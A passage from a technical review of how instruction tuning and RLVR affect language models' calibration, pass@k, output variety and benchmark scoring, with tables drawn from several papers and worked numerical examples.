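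SFT may sometimes harm calibration. *BaseCal* (Tan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested OLMo 2 on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, after each stage of its tuning, and found worse calibration than in the base model at every stage, including SFT. The paper measured confidence as the average probability of the tokens in the answer. That average also reflects how predictable the wording is, so it could rise just because SFT had taught the model a standard way of phrasing answers. But SFT could also cause real overconfidence, because its examples state facts that the model may not have learned in pretraining, and the theory predicts calibration only on questions like those in the training data.

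Written-out reasoning also made models poorly calibrated, including base models. On GSM8K, the base models became underconfident when they reasoned before answering. If 30 of 50 sampled solutions reach the right total and the other 20 reach various wrong ones, the model's confidence is only 0.60 even though its most common answer is right. The most common answer was right on nearly every question. Tuned models that reasoned were also underconfident on GSM8K, but they were overconfident on a set of mostly competition-level problems. The base models were well calibrated on the same problems when they had to answer immediately, so the mathematics itself did not cause the miscalibration. A comparison in which both models reason can therefore show a calibration error that has little to do with tuning.

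### The training and the conversation

People usually test tuned models inside a chat template and base models without one, so the template could cause some of the difference in calibration. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) separates the effect of the template from that of tuning by also testing tuned models with the base models' plain prompt. The table gives expected calibration error (ECE) on MMLU, computed over the probabilities of all answer options.

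| Model | Base | Tuned, plain prompt | Tuned, chat template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.066 | 0.118 | 0.167 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.057 | 0.080 | 0.109 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.043 | 0.240 | 0.242 |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.040 | 0.113 | 0.137 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.062 | 0.384 | 0.421 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.103 | 0.223 | 0.245 |

On average, tuning raised expected calibration error (ECE) by 0.131 with the plain prompt, and adding the template raised it by another 0.027, so about five sixths of the increase came from the tuning itself. Average accuracy also rose, from 68% to 72% with the plain prompt and 73% with the template. The increase in ECE varied widely between model families. After tuning, Llama 3.1 70B was about as well calibrated as the base version of Gemma 3 27B, which suggests that tuning does not have to cause severe overconfidence.

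The conversational format had a larger effect when the researchers asked about confidence directly. They showed each tuned model a question with an answer and asked how likely the answer was to be correct. The same answer appeared either in the assistant's turn, as if the model had written it, or in the user's message. Confidence was higher when the answer was in the assistant's turn. The average difference was 18 percentage points when the models gave a percentage and 27 when they chose from a scale from "very low" to "very high". A third method, which uses the probability of the word "true" when the model judges the answer, gave a difference of 16 points.

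GPT-5.2 showed the same tendency, with differences of 8 to 22 points. Sycophancy, the tendency of tuned models to agree with their users, would instead have raised confidence in the users' answers. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues suggest that a model treats having given an answer as evidence that the answer is good. But when asking for a percentage, they wrote "your answer" in one prompt and "the answer" in the other, which could account for part of the effect.

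One simple proposed repair is to copy the model's answer into a new user message and ask there how confident it is in that answer. On MMLU, this lowered ECE by 0.10 to 0.26 on average, depending on how the model was asked. It needs only an extra query and can't reduce accuracy, because the original answer stays the same.

The MMLU figures probably overstate the benefit, though. The researchers asked about all four options for each question, and three of the four are wrong, so almost anything that lowers confidence across the board will lower ECE. Confidence could fall a long way before it was too low, because the models' stated confidences in the four options added up to far more than 100%, and still did when the answers came from the user. The gains were mostly smaller on three other sets of questions. Judging by the paper's figures for the "true" method, the repair brought both Llama models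 to about the level of their base versions, but left Gemma 3 4B with an ECE of around 0.40, compared with 0.02 for its base version.

### Correcting the confidence and keeping the answers

The oldest repair is to rescale the model's output temperature. If $z_i$ is the model's raw score for option $i$, its probability becomes

$$p_i=\frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

A temperature $T$ above 1 makes the probabilities more even. For example, if a model gives one option 0.94 and the other three 0.02 each, a temperature of 2.5 changes these to about 0.61 and 0.13 each. The order of the options stays the same, so accuracy does too. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues at Anthropic found in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022) that a single temperature of 2.5 largely corrected the calibration of a model trained with RLHF on several tests. If one number can correct most of the miscalibration,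 the tuned model must still have much of the information about which answers are doubtful.

To choose the temperature, testers need questions with known answers and access to the model's probabilities. Users of closed models often have neither, but they can ask the model to state its confidence in words or as a percentage. In *Just Ask for Calibration* (2023), Tian, Mitchell and colleagues found that for models trained with RLHF, stated confidence was usually better calibrated than the model's own probabilities, often with about half the ECE.

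Later results are mixed. Tian and colleagues compared the two on three tuned models and five sets of questions, and stated confidence had the lower ECE in 13 of the 15 cases. In Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues' tests on MMLU, stated confidence was worse for all six models. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues asked for a confidence for every option, including those the model would not have chosen, whereas Tian and colleagues asked about the model's best guesses. Stated confidence may therefore be a reasonable guide to how far to trust a model's answer but a poor way to compare alternatives.

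Tan and colleagues' own method, BaseCal, uses the base model to check the tuned one. The tuned model writes an answer $y$ as usual. The researchers then feed the question and answer to the base model and take the average probability that it gives to the answer's tokens:

$$c(x,y)=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}P_{\text{base}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})$$

Here $T$ is the number of tokens in the answer, not a temperature. The base model never has to follow an instruction, which avoids its main weakness. The method requires running a second model, so the researchers also trained a cheaper version, which converts the tuned model's internal activations into an estimate of the base model's. Averaged over the 15 cases, their results come to:

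| Source of confidence | Needs known answers | Average ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Tuned model's own probabilities | No | 0.370 |
| Confidence stated in words | No | 0.287 |
| Base model's probabilities, cheaper version | No | 0.186 |
| Base model's probabilities | No | 0.164 |
| Tuned model's probabilities, rescaled | Yes | 0.087 |

Using the base model's probabilities removed more than half of the calibration error without any labelled answers. Where labels were available, rescaling reduced the error further, except on MMLU. Rescaling left expected calibration errors (ECEs) on MMLU of 0.226 for Qwen2.5 7B and 0.171 for OLMo 2 7B, compared with 0.039 and 0.047 using the base models' probabilities.

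For Llama 3.1 8B on MMLU, rescaling the tuned model's probabilities and using the base model's gave almost the same ECE, 0.031 and 0.038. But the Brier scores were 0.202 and 0.147, so the base model's probabilities were much better at separating right answers from wrong ones. In this case, at least, the tuned model's probabilities had lost information that rescaling could not recover. On TriviaQA, the Brier scores were nearly equal.

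### Changing the model

Xiao and colleagues repair calibration by further training models that have already been through RLHF or DPO. Their method, calibration-aware fine-tuning, trains them to give the correct letter on 3,000 multiple-choice questions. This is ordinary SFT, and they found that adding an explicit penalty for miscalibration made little difference at this stage. They tested the models on other questions from the same three datasets and measured calibration using only the confidence in the chosen answer.

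| Model | ECE before | ECE, rescaled | ECE, fine-tuned | Accuracy before (%) | Accuracy, fine-tuned (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B (Tülu) | 0.195 | 0.113 | 0.024 | 62.3 | 64.1 |
| Vicuna 7B | 0.142 | 0.060 | 0.038 | 43.4 | 44.8 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.156 | 0.067 | 0.054 | 62.1 | 66.1 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.201 | 0.080 | 0.065 | 63.3 | 65.1 |

Fine-tuning gave a lower ECE than rescaling for all four models and slightly raised accuracy. However, Xiao and colleagues also report an ECE that counts the confidence in every option, and by that measure rescaling did better for all four models on the same questions. On a dataset they had not used in training, the ECE that counts only the chosen answer was lower with fine-tuning for two models and with rescaling for the other two. The advantage of fine-tuning is therefore less clear than the table suggests.

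The researchers also chose these models because they were poorly calibrated. They passed over Meta's own tuned version of Llama 3.1 8B, partly because its calibration was already decent. Their results show that a badly calibrated model can recover, but a typical tuned model may improve less.

The extra training seems to have done little harm to the models as assistants. When GPT-4 compared replies from before and after, the fine-tuned versions won 46% to 62% of the time. Xiao and colleagues argue that a model can become perfectly calibrated without losing accuracy only up to some threshold of accuracy. A version trained on the question text as well as the answers reached 83% accuracy with Llama, but its ECE was 0.090, nearly four times that of the simpler method. Most of its extra accuracy disappeared on the unfamiliar dataset. A model trained only to minimise calibration error had an ECE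 near 0 but an accuracy of 25%, the same as guessing.

Hu and colleagues avoid further training by averaging the weights of the base and tuned models. In its simplest form, the merged model has weights

$$\theta=(1-\lambda)\,\theta_{\text{base}}+\lambda\,\theta_{\text{tuned}}$$

so that $\lambda=0$ gives the base model and $\lambda=1$ gives the tuned one. Their main results use a variant that follows a curve between the two sets of weights instead of a straight line, with almost identical effects. For Gemma 3 12B, these were:

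| Share of tuned weights ($\lambda$) | MMLU-Pro accuracy (%) | MMLU-Pro ECE | IFEval (%) | Hardest MATH problems (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (base) | 42.4 | 0.024 | 19.4 | 16.3 |
| 0.5 | 44.1 | 0.265 | 47.5 | 43.0 |
| 0.9 | 41.4 | 0.430 | 76.2 | 55.1 |
| 1 (tuned) | 39.8 | 0.533 | 77.1 | 55.8 |

An equal mix of base and tuned weights halved the tuned model's ECE on MMLU-Pro and was more accurate there than either parent, but it lost nearly 30 points on IFEval and 13 on mathematics. Hu and colleagues emphasise the MMLU-Pro result and conclude that calibration and capability need not conflict, which is true of the knowledge questions but not of these other tasks. With 90% tuned weights, the model kept almost all of its ability to follow instructions but recovered only about a fifth of its lost calibration.

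The trade-off was worse for Llama 3.1 8B. With 90% tuned weights, its ECE on a set of difficult reasoning tasks fell from 0.198 to 0.074 with no loss of accuracy on those tasks, but its IFEval score dropped from 73.0% to 39.2%. Someone who wants an assistant would probably do better to rescale the tuned model's probabilities, which doesn't change its behaviour. But merging needs no labelled answers, and it can restore some of the variety in a model's writing.

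Merging can also weaken safety training. On ToxiGen, a test of toxic text where higher scores are safer, Gemma 3 12B scored 86.4 after tuning, 58.2 as a merge with 90% tuned weights, and 43.2 as a base model. Hu and colleagues' figures don't quite support their argument that no merged model is less safe than the base model, which anyone can already download, because every merge of Qwen2.5 7B scored slightly below its base model on the same test.

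## Repeated sampling: variety of answers and problems solved in many tries

Most accuracy tests give a model one try at each question, but a user can also draw many answers and keep the best. Variety then matters, because ten copies of one wrong answer are no more useful than one. Models trained with reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) nearly always beat their base models when each gets one try, but with hundreds of tries, the base model often catches up and sometimes overtakes. Researchers disagree about whether this means RLVR adds no new ability.

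### How pass@k works

pass@k is the probability that at least one of k sampled answers to a problem is correct. A tester could draw exactly k answers and check whether any is right, but the result would depend heavily on luck. The usual method draws a larger number $n$, counts the $c$ correct ones, and works out how often a random selection of $k$ would include a correct answer:

$$\text{pass@}k=1-\frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

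The fraction is the share of selections that contain only wrong answers. If one of five samples is correct, six of the ten possible pairs contain no correct answer, so pass@2 is 0.4. Treating the success rate as exactly 1/5 would give $1-0.8^2=0.36$, and this method underestimates pass@2 on average. A model's score on a test is the average over the test's problems.

Suppose a tuned model solves 60% of problems with probability 0.9 per try and never solves the rest, while its base model solves every problem with probability 0.1. Their scores are

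$$\text{tuned: } 0.6\,(1-0.1^k)\qquad\text{base: } 1-0.9^k$$

| Tries | Tuned (%) | Base (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 54.0 | 10.0 |
| 8 | 60.0 | 57.0 |
| 9 | 60.0 | 61.3 |
| 50 | 60.0 | 99.5 |

The base model solves more problems than the tuned model when each gets at least nine tries per problem. The tuned model is still the better choice for a single answer, but someone who could easily check 50 answers would choose the base model.

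### Base models and their RLVR versions

Crossings like this one appear in real models. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared models before and after RLVR on mathematics, code and problems with images. The mathematics tests used Qwen2.5 base models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters and Llama 3.1 8B. The researchers allowed up to 128 tries on most of the larger test sets and 1,024 on two small sets of competition problems, AIME 2024 and AMC 2023.

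Both versions of each model received the same prompt, with no worked examples. This probably put the base models at a disadvantage, since they often produced badly formatted or nonsensical text, so their recovery at large k is more impressive. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) describes a developer using a very similar set-up for hard problems, partly because worked examples can limit how long a base model reasons.

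The RLVR models were ahead with one try, but the base models generally overtook them with many. On Minerva, a test that includes many physics problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about 9 points at 128 tries. On AIME 2024, the 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once. Its RLVR version solved 19, all of which the base model also solved.

The researchers also trained Qwen2.5 7B themselves on 2,000 problems from Omni-MATH, a collection of very hard math problems, and tested it on 821 others. They used GRPO, a common RLVR algorithm.

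| Qwen2.5 7B | Omni-MATH, 1 try (%) | Omni-MATH, 256 tries (%) | MATH500, 1 try (%) | MATH500, 256 tries (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 10.2 | 69.1 | 34.5 | 96.2 |
| After 150 steps | 25.1 | 68.3 | 74.4 | 97.2 |
| After 300 steps | 27.1 | 66.6 | 75.4 | 96.0 |
| After 450 steps | 28.3 | 63.9 | 76.3 | 95.4 |

RLVR training nearly tripled the one-try score on Omni-MATH, but the score at 256 tries fell by 5 points, or about 43 problems. On MATH500, the changes at 256 tries were only a few problems in either direction. Yue and colleagues also trained the same base model with six algorithms. At 256 tries, all six trained versions scored slightly higher than the base model on MATH500, and three did so on the Omni-MATH test problems. These results don't quite support their claim that base models consistently overtake RLVR models on all benchmarks. A safer reading is that RLVR greatly improved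 one-try scores but had little effect on scores at 256 tries.

The code and image experiments provide less evidence about base models because they started from models that already had some instruction tuning, but they show a similar pattern for RLVR.

Distillation, by contrast, produced a version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, trained on DeepSeek-R1's written solutions, that scored well above its base model at every k tested. Further training can therefore extend the range of problems a small model solves, at least when the solutions it trains on come from a stronger model.

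### How training could lose rare solutions

GRPO samples a group of answers to each problem and gives each one an "advantage",

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

where $r_i$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Training makes answers with a positive advantage likelier and the others less likely. If every answer in the group is wrong, all the rewards are equal and the model learns nothing from that problem.

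If the base model solves a problem 2% of the time, a group of eight answers will contain no correct one about 85% of the time. Meanwhile, training on easier problems keeps changing the model and can remove the rare solution before it is ever rewarded. With groups of 32, the chance of having no correct answer falls to about 52%. Yue and colleagues found a higher pass@128 when they raised the group size from 8 to 32, although they trained that version for fewer steps.

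*When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real* (2026) reaches the compatible conclusion that a crossing reflects how training moves probability between problems, not a fixed ceiling set by the base model. If so, a different training method could avoid the loss.

Reduced randomness explains only part of the pass@k gap between the RLVR model and the base model. When Yue and colleagues raised the RLVR model's temperature until its output was about as varied as the base model's, its pass@k improved slightly but stayed below the base model's.

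### Lucky guesses

A model can reach the correct answer through bad reasoning, and with enough tries it probably will. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a program guessing uniformly at random would have about a 64% chance of hitting the correct one at least once in 1,024 tries. Base models don't guess uniformly, but a single correct answer in that many tries is still weak evidence that a model can solve the problem.

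Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, therefore counted an answer only if the reasoning was also correct. They compared Qwen2.5-32B with DAPO-Qwen-32B, an RLVR model built from it, and had an 8-billion-parameter reasoning model check each solution several times. When only the answers were scored, the base model caught up as usual. When the reasoning also had to be correct, the RLVR model stayed clearly ahead on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 at every k up to 1,024. The gap was less apparent on two easier sets, and on Minerva the RLVR model showed no improvement.

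Wen and colleagues argue that rewarding right answers also rewards sound reasoning, as long as sound reasoning leads to right answers more often than flawed reasoning does. Suppose 30% of a model's attempts reason correctly, and these are right 90% of the time, compared with 20% for the others. The average reward is 0.41, so sound attempts average 0.49 above it and flawed ones 0.21 below. But flawed attempts that happen to be right still get reinforced. Even late in the researchers' own training run, many correct answers to the easier training problems contained faulty reasoning.

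To check whether correct answers were lucky guesses, Yue and colleagues read the solutions to the hardest problems each model solved, meaning those it got right in under 5% of tries. On GSM8K, the base model had at least one valid solution for 24 of 25 such problems, and the RLVR model for 23 of 25. On AIME 2024, after the researchers removed problems that looked easy to guess, the base model had a valid solution for five of six, excluding one unclear case, and the RLVR model for four of six. The code results followed the same pattern, and it is nearly impossible for a program to pass a set of tests by luck.

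Lucky guesses inflate base models' scores on AIME, but they can't fully explain how base models catch up with RLVR models over many tries. The estimated inflation depends on the judge in Wen and colleagues' study, which passed reasoning only if it was both accurate and complete. A base model's terser solutions might therefore fail as incomplete even if they contained no mistakes. The RLVR model still led under both the strictest and the most lenient ways of combining the judge's verdicts, and the researchers checked some of the hardest cases by hand.

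### Whether training can reach new problems

Yue and colleagues' strongest claim is that the base model could already produce everything the RLVR model does. They support this partly with perplexity, which measures how unexpected a text is to a model, averaged over its tokens. The RLVR model's solutions to two AIME problems had low perplexity under the base model, which suggested that the base model was likely to write them.

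Because perplexity averages over tokens, it can be low even when the model rarely takes a crucial step. Suppose a base model gives one crucial token in a 200-token solution a probability of 0.001 and every other token 0.9. The solution's perplexity is 1.15, barely above the 1.11 it would have if the crucial token were as likely as the others, but the model would take that step only about once in a thousand tries.

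*Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that, after 1,000 steps with a modified training objective, Qwen3-4B solved three AIME 2025 problems that neither its base model nor a version trained with GRPO had solved. The 15 correct solutions had high perplexity under the base model. Three problems are not many, but this kind of evidence would count against Yue and colleagues' view.

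Longer or more selective training may also help models solve new problems. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), a survey, describes ProRL, an extended training method with which models kept solving new problems on some difficult coding and unfamiliar tasks but levelled off on others. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) tracked individual problems through training. Some that the base model had failed in all 256 tries became solvable, but a growing number of others became unsolvable, so the total solved could fall despite the gains.

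Chance could explain part of that result. A model that solves a problem 0.2% of the time has a 60% chance of failing in all 256 tries, so an unchanged model tested again would also appear to gain some problems and lose others. In a second experiment, which mostly avoids this issue, the researchers trained the model only on the hardest group of problems, and its overall pass@256 rose above the base model's on difficult benchmarks.

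The effect of reinforcement learning also depends on the model it starts from. In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026), reinforcement learning after SFT on the same questions improved pass@1 but gave little or no gain at larger k. Applied directly to a pretraining checkpoint, it raised both pass@1 and pass@32. The paper suggests that SFT had already shown the model correct solutions, leaving less to discover. However, 32 tries is well short of the point where many of Yue and colleagues' curves crossed.

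Tasks that involve several rounds of tool use provide further exceptions. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) reports that in one of three task categories, the trained agent started slightly behind, at 33.5% against 36.3%, but was 4 points ahead by 64 tries. Usually the trained model starts ahead and is then overtaken. In *KARL* (2026), a trained research agent scored higher with the best of two tries than GLM 4.5 Air, the model it started from, did with the best of 16. Neither result is clean evidence about base models, because such agents usually start from models that can already follow instructions.

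Part of the disagreement is about what counts as having an ability. A language model gives every possible text some probability above zero, so strictly speaking, no training can produce an answer that was impossible before. Suppose a solution needs 12 correct steps and the base model gets each one right 40% of the time. It will succeed about once in 60,000 tries. If training raises each step to 95%, the model succeeds more than half the time. For anyone who can make only a limited number of tries, the model has gained an ability, though the change could also be described as sharpening. *Primitives and Paths* (2026) similarly treats pass@k at large k as a useful but imperfect measure of what a model can reach.

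### Memorised problems

If a model saw the test problems in pretraining, it may recall an answer in one of many tries without solving the problem. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found signs of this contamination in Qwen2.5 on MATH-500, AMC and AIME, which are among the model and benchmark pairings that Yue and colleagues relied on most. To avoid contamination, Wu and colleagues generated new arithmetic problems. On these, RLVR with accurate rewards steadily improved the model beyond its base model's limit, but random or incorrect rewards did not.

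This weakens the evidence for a ceiling but doesn't reverse it. Long arithmetic problems depend more on careful execution than on new ideas, so they may be unusually easy to improve on. Contamination would also inflate RLVR's gains at one try, since training could teach the model to give a memorised answer reliably. *Mirage or Method?* found that several surprising results, such as learning as much from one example as from a whole dataset, mostly appeared when the starting model already had a high pass@k on the task. Ordinary reinforcement learning still worked on harder tasks.

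Published comparisons can also give the two models different numbers of tries. In *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Tu, Wu and colleagues (2025) matched the sampling budgets, prompts and dataset versions, and found that several well-known gains shrank or disappeared.

These studies show that RLVR on open models mostly makes existing solutions more reliable, and that continued training on the same problems can lose some rare ones. The longer runs and modified objectives provide counterexamples, so these effects are not inevitable. Only the companies that build the largest closed models can run the same comparison on them.

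### Better answers from an unchanged base model

If RLVR mainly makes a model's likely solutions likelier, a better sampling method might do the same without training. Karan and Du (2025) tested this idea in *Reasoning with Sampling*. They aimed to sample a text $x$ in proportion to $p(x)^\alpha$, with $\alpha=4$, instead of with its ordinary probability $p(x)$. Raising probabilities to this power favours texts that were already likely.

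This differs from lowering the temperature, which sharpens one token at a time without looking ahead. Suppose opening A leads to a single solution with probability 0.4, and opening B leads to three solutions with probability 0.2 each. With $\alpha=2$, the two methods weigh the openings as follows:

$$\text{low temperature: } 0.4^2 \text{ against } 0.6^2\qquad\text{power sampling: } 0.4^2 \text{ against } 3\times0.2^2$$

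Low temperature reduces the chance of choosing A from 40% to 31%. Power sampling raises it to 57%, because A leads to the most likely complete solution.

Nobody can compute these weights exactly for long texts, since there are far too many possible continuations. Karan and Du approximate them with repeated rewriting. The model writes a block of 192 tokens, and the algorithm picks a random position and has the model rewrite everything after it. The algorithm then keeps the new version $x'$ in place of the old version $x$ with probability

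$$\min\left\{1,\ \frac{p(x')^\alpha\,q(x\mid x')}{p(x)^\alpha\,q(x'\mid x)}\right\}$$

where $q$ is the chance of proposing one version from the other and corrects for how easily the model writes each. After ten such attempts, the model adds another block and the process repeats over the whole text so far. The algorithm never checks whether an answer is correct.

The comparison with GRPO, trained on MATH problems, gave these one-try results:

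| Model and method | MATH500 (%) | HumanEval (code, %) | GPQA (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, plain sampling | 49.6 | 32.9 | 27.8 |
| Low temperature | 69.0 | 51.2 | 35.3 |
| Power sampling | 74.8 | 57.3 | 38.9 |
| After GRPO | 78.5 | 53.7 | 39.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, plain sampling | 49.8 | 32.9 | 27.8 |
| Low temperature | 62.8 | 52.4 | 30.3 |
| Power sampling | 70.6 | 62.2 | 31.8 |
| After GRPO | 74.0 | 56.1 | 35.4 |

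On MATH500, power sampling closed about 86% of the gap between each base model and its GRPO version, and low temperature alone closed more than half. Much of the apparent benefit of training in a one-try comparison can therefore come from sampling the base model badly. Power sampling's lead on HumanEval is less surprising, because the GRPO models were trained on mathematics rather than code.

Power sampling also kept the base model's variety. On MATH500 with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, it beat GRPO at every k above 1 and matched the base model at large k. It uses about nine times as many tokens per answer, and this extra computation recurs with every question, whereas training happens only once. The results are limited because both base models come from the Qwen2.5 family, with its contamination problem, and the third model, Phi-3.5-mini-instruct, was already instruction-tuned. *Sample Where You Struggle*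 (2026) proposes a later version of the method guided by the model's uncertainty.

### Variety in ordinary answers

RLVR is only one kind of tuning, and mathematics problems have one right answer. In *The Alignment Tax*, a preprint by a single independent researcher, Liu (2026) used ordinary questions from TruthfulQA, drawing ten answers to each and grouping those that seemed to mean the same thing. All ten answers fell into one group for 28.5% of questions with the tuned Qwen3-14B, compared with 1.0% for its base model.

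The figure varied widely between tuned models, from 5.5% for Llama 3.2 3B to 1.0% for Mistral 7B and 0.5% for Tülu 3, which went through SFT, DPO and RLVR. For Zephyr, a tuned version of Mistral 7B, it rose from 0% in the base model to 1.5% after SFT and 4.0% after DPO. Liu attributes the loss of variety to DPO, which fits the "preference collapse" that Xiao and colleagues describe. However, the Tülu 3 result shows that a developer can use DPO and avoid nearly all of this loss.

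These percentages measure wording more than meaning. Liu's main method groups answers by how many pairs of neighbouring words they share, so "No, coughing won't help" and "There is no evidence that it works" would count as different answers, although both reject the same myth. This method would make a tuned model with standard phrasing look repetitive and a base model that worded one opinion ten ways look varied. In a larger test of tuned output, the share of questions whose answers all fell into one group rose from 40% to 79% when Liu used a measure based on meaning. The wording-based measure may therefore miss repetition, perhaps in base models as well.

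In the same larger test, raising the temperature reduced the share only partly, from 62% at 0.3 to 40% at 1.0 and 38% at 1.5.

Kirk and colleagues (2023) found that RLHF models performed better than SFT models on inputs unlike their training data, but gave less varied outputs. Both kinds of model were tuned, so the comparison shows what RLHF adds to SFT and doesn't measure the overall effect of tuning on a base model.

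### Randomness, creativity and style

Some tasks themselves require variety. West and Potts (2025) compared base and tuned models on generating random numbers, creative writing, and games such as rock-paper-scissors, where a predictable player loses. Base models tended to do better. Tuned models favoured certain numbers, wrote pleasant but less original poems, and became predictable in some game positions. The base models' advantage on these tasks does not depend on picking the best of many samples.

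Matching a given style is a related skill. *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* gave models the first 500 words of human texts in many genres and compared their continuations with the human originals. Base models continued the text without instructions, but tuned models tended to treat it as a problem to solve, for example by summarising or rating it, so they needed an instruction to continue in the same style.

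The researchers scored each text on six dimensions that linguists use to describe genres, such as how narrative it is. People's style drifts within a text, so the benchmark divides a model's average shift by how much the shift between the two halves of the human originals varies. Most models moved from a personal, interactive style towards a more informational one and made references more explicit, but they matched how narrative the originals were fairly well. With the right prompt and temperature, some models stayed very close to the originals.

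Both base and tuned models show that general pattern, so tuning need not be its cause. A shift in the average is also different from a loss of variety. A model could make every text slightly more formal and still write novels differently from legal notices. It could also match the human average while writing everything in the same middling style.

### When lost variety is lost ability

Whether a loss of variety matters depends on how the samples are used. If a program can check them, as with code that has tests, even rare correct answers are valuable because the user can find and keep them. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) makes this point about problems that a model solves only occasionally. Repeated attempts and search can turn those occasional successes into solved problems, but they add little when the first answer is already right. Losing these rare solutions reduces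 what the whole system can do, even if the model's one-try score rises.

Without a checker, the advantage is much smaller. If a base model is right 10% of the time, the user cannot tell which of its answers to trust. Taking the most common answer helps only if the wrong answers are scattered enough that none appears more often than the right one.

Variety also matters when a task depends on the whole set of answers rather than any single one. For example, a researcher might want to simulate 100 survey respondents from a population in which 70% prefer tea to coffee. If the model answers "tea" every time, each answer is plausible, but the survey shows 100% preferring tea instead of about 70%. Brainstorming, generating varied training data and playing games unpredictably also require variety. It doesn't matter for someone who asks once for the melting point of lead, as long as the answer is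 correct.

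## Changing the prompt, the sampling and the scoring while the model stays the same

Karan and Du raised a base model's score on MATH500 by 25 points through better sampling, without changing its weights. Changing the prompt or the program that marks the answers can shift a score by as much or more. Poor choices of prompt, sampling or scoring have often made base models look weaker than they are, but they have also affected tuned models this way. Some published gaps between base and tuned models are therefore largely due to differences in how the models were tested.

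### One sum, several marks

Suppose a team plays 22 games and wins 8 more than it loses. How many does it win? Luan, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *BOSE*, use a problem like this to explain why ordinary tests suit base models badly. The answer is 15. Imagine a base model that works this out correctly, with 7 losses and 15 wins, and then finishes in one of the ways below. (The outputs are invented.)

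| How the output ends | Where the program looks | Answer found | Mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The answer is 15." | Last number | 15 | Right |
| "The answer is 15.", then a new problem whose answer is 36 | Last number | 36 | Wrong |
| The same text | Last number before the word "Problem" | 15 | Right |
| "The answer is 15." | Inside a LaTeX box | None | Wrong |
| "The team won 15 games and lost 7." | Last number | 7 | Wrong |

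Many tests ask for the final answer inside the box-drawing command of LaTeX, a typesetting language for mathematics. Base models are less likely than instruction-tuned models to use the command or to stop after answering, so they lose more marks under strict answer extraction even when their arithmetic is just as good.

Luan and colleagues designed a format for base models that replaces the instruction with the labels "Problem:" and "Solution:". A few solved problems in the same layout come before the question, and generation stops when the model writes "Problem:" again. They compared this format with three alternatives on five mathematics tests and one logic test. The table gives average scores for the base models.

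| Base model | Instruction only | Instruction and examples | Labels only | Labels and examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4.48 | 12.06 | 15.78 | 36.88 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 6.54 | 12.94 | 25.55 | 49.21 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 5.68 | 21.98 | 13.45 | 44.92 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 7.03 | 22.99 | 23.91 | 52.48 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 44.34 | 35.56 | 48.22 | 55.35 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 58.54 | 36.04 | 46.40 | 60.50 |

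On the logic test, Llama 3.1 8B scored exactly 0 when prompted with only an instruction and 71.03% when prompted with labels and examples. The zero is therefore not a good measure of its logical ability.

The researchers also checked how much answer extraction was lowering Llama 3.1 8B's scores, by having a language model judge the same outputs. On Gaokao2023EN, a set of exam questions, the judge raised the score for the instruction-only prompt from 1.04% to 4.94%, while the judged score for the prompt with labels and examples was 24.42%. On CollegeMath, the judge raised the instruction-only score from 2.91% to 9.94%, compared with 24.41% for the prompt with labels and examples. The judge recovered some correct answers that extraction had missed, but in most of the failures the model had never written the right answer, so the prompt lowered the scores more than extraction did.

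The labels do not always help. With labels but no examples, four of the six models scored 0 on Minerva, including Qwen2.5 72B, which scored 36.03% with an ordinary instruction. Examples can also lower scores. Adding them to the instruction reduced Qwen2.5 72B's score on a Chinese-language mathematics test from 68.40% to 6.40%. The examples may have led the model to continue with more questions, and this prompt had no label to mark where it should stop.

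A higher score isn't necessarily a more accurate one, so Luan and colleagues looked for a sign that the new scores meant something. They ranked six Llama base models by score and compared the order with that of the tuned versions, using Kendall's rank correlation:

$$\tau=\frac{4P}{n(n-1)}-1$$

Here $n$ is the number of models and $P$ is the number of pairs that both rankings put in the same order. Six models make 15 pairs. On CMath, a Chinese school mathematics test, the rankings agreed on 11 pairs when the base models received only an instruction ($\tau=0.467$) and on 14 when they received labels and examples ($\tau=0.867$). The average correlation over the six tests rose from 0.412 to 0.778.

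This suggests that the better format measures something that lasts through tuning. The evidence was weaker for 16 small models that the team trained itself, where the average correlation rose only from 0.073 to 0.261. The experiment also can't measure the gap between base and tuned models, because the tuned models received an ordinary instruction with no examples.

### Ranking letters or ranking answers

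Multiple-choice tests can avoid extraction by comparing probabilities, but the tester still has to choose whether to compare option letters or full answer texts. In another invented example, a weak base model might give "Beijing" a probability of 0.6 and "Shanghai" 0.03 after "The capital of China is". If the prompt instead lists Beijing as A and Shanghai as B, the same model might give A 0.30 and B 0.35, because it tends to give B a slightly higher probability whatever the question. The model associates the right city with the question but cannot yet connect it to a letter.

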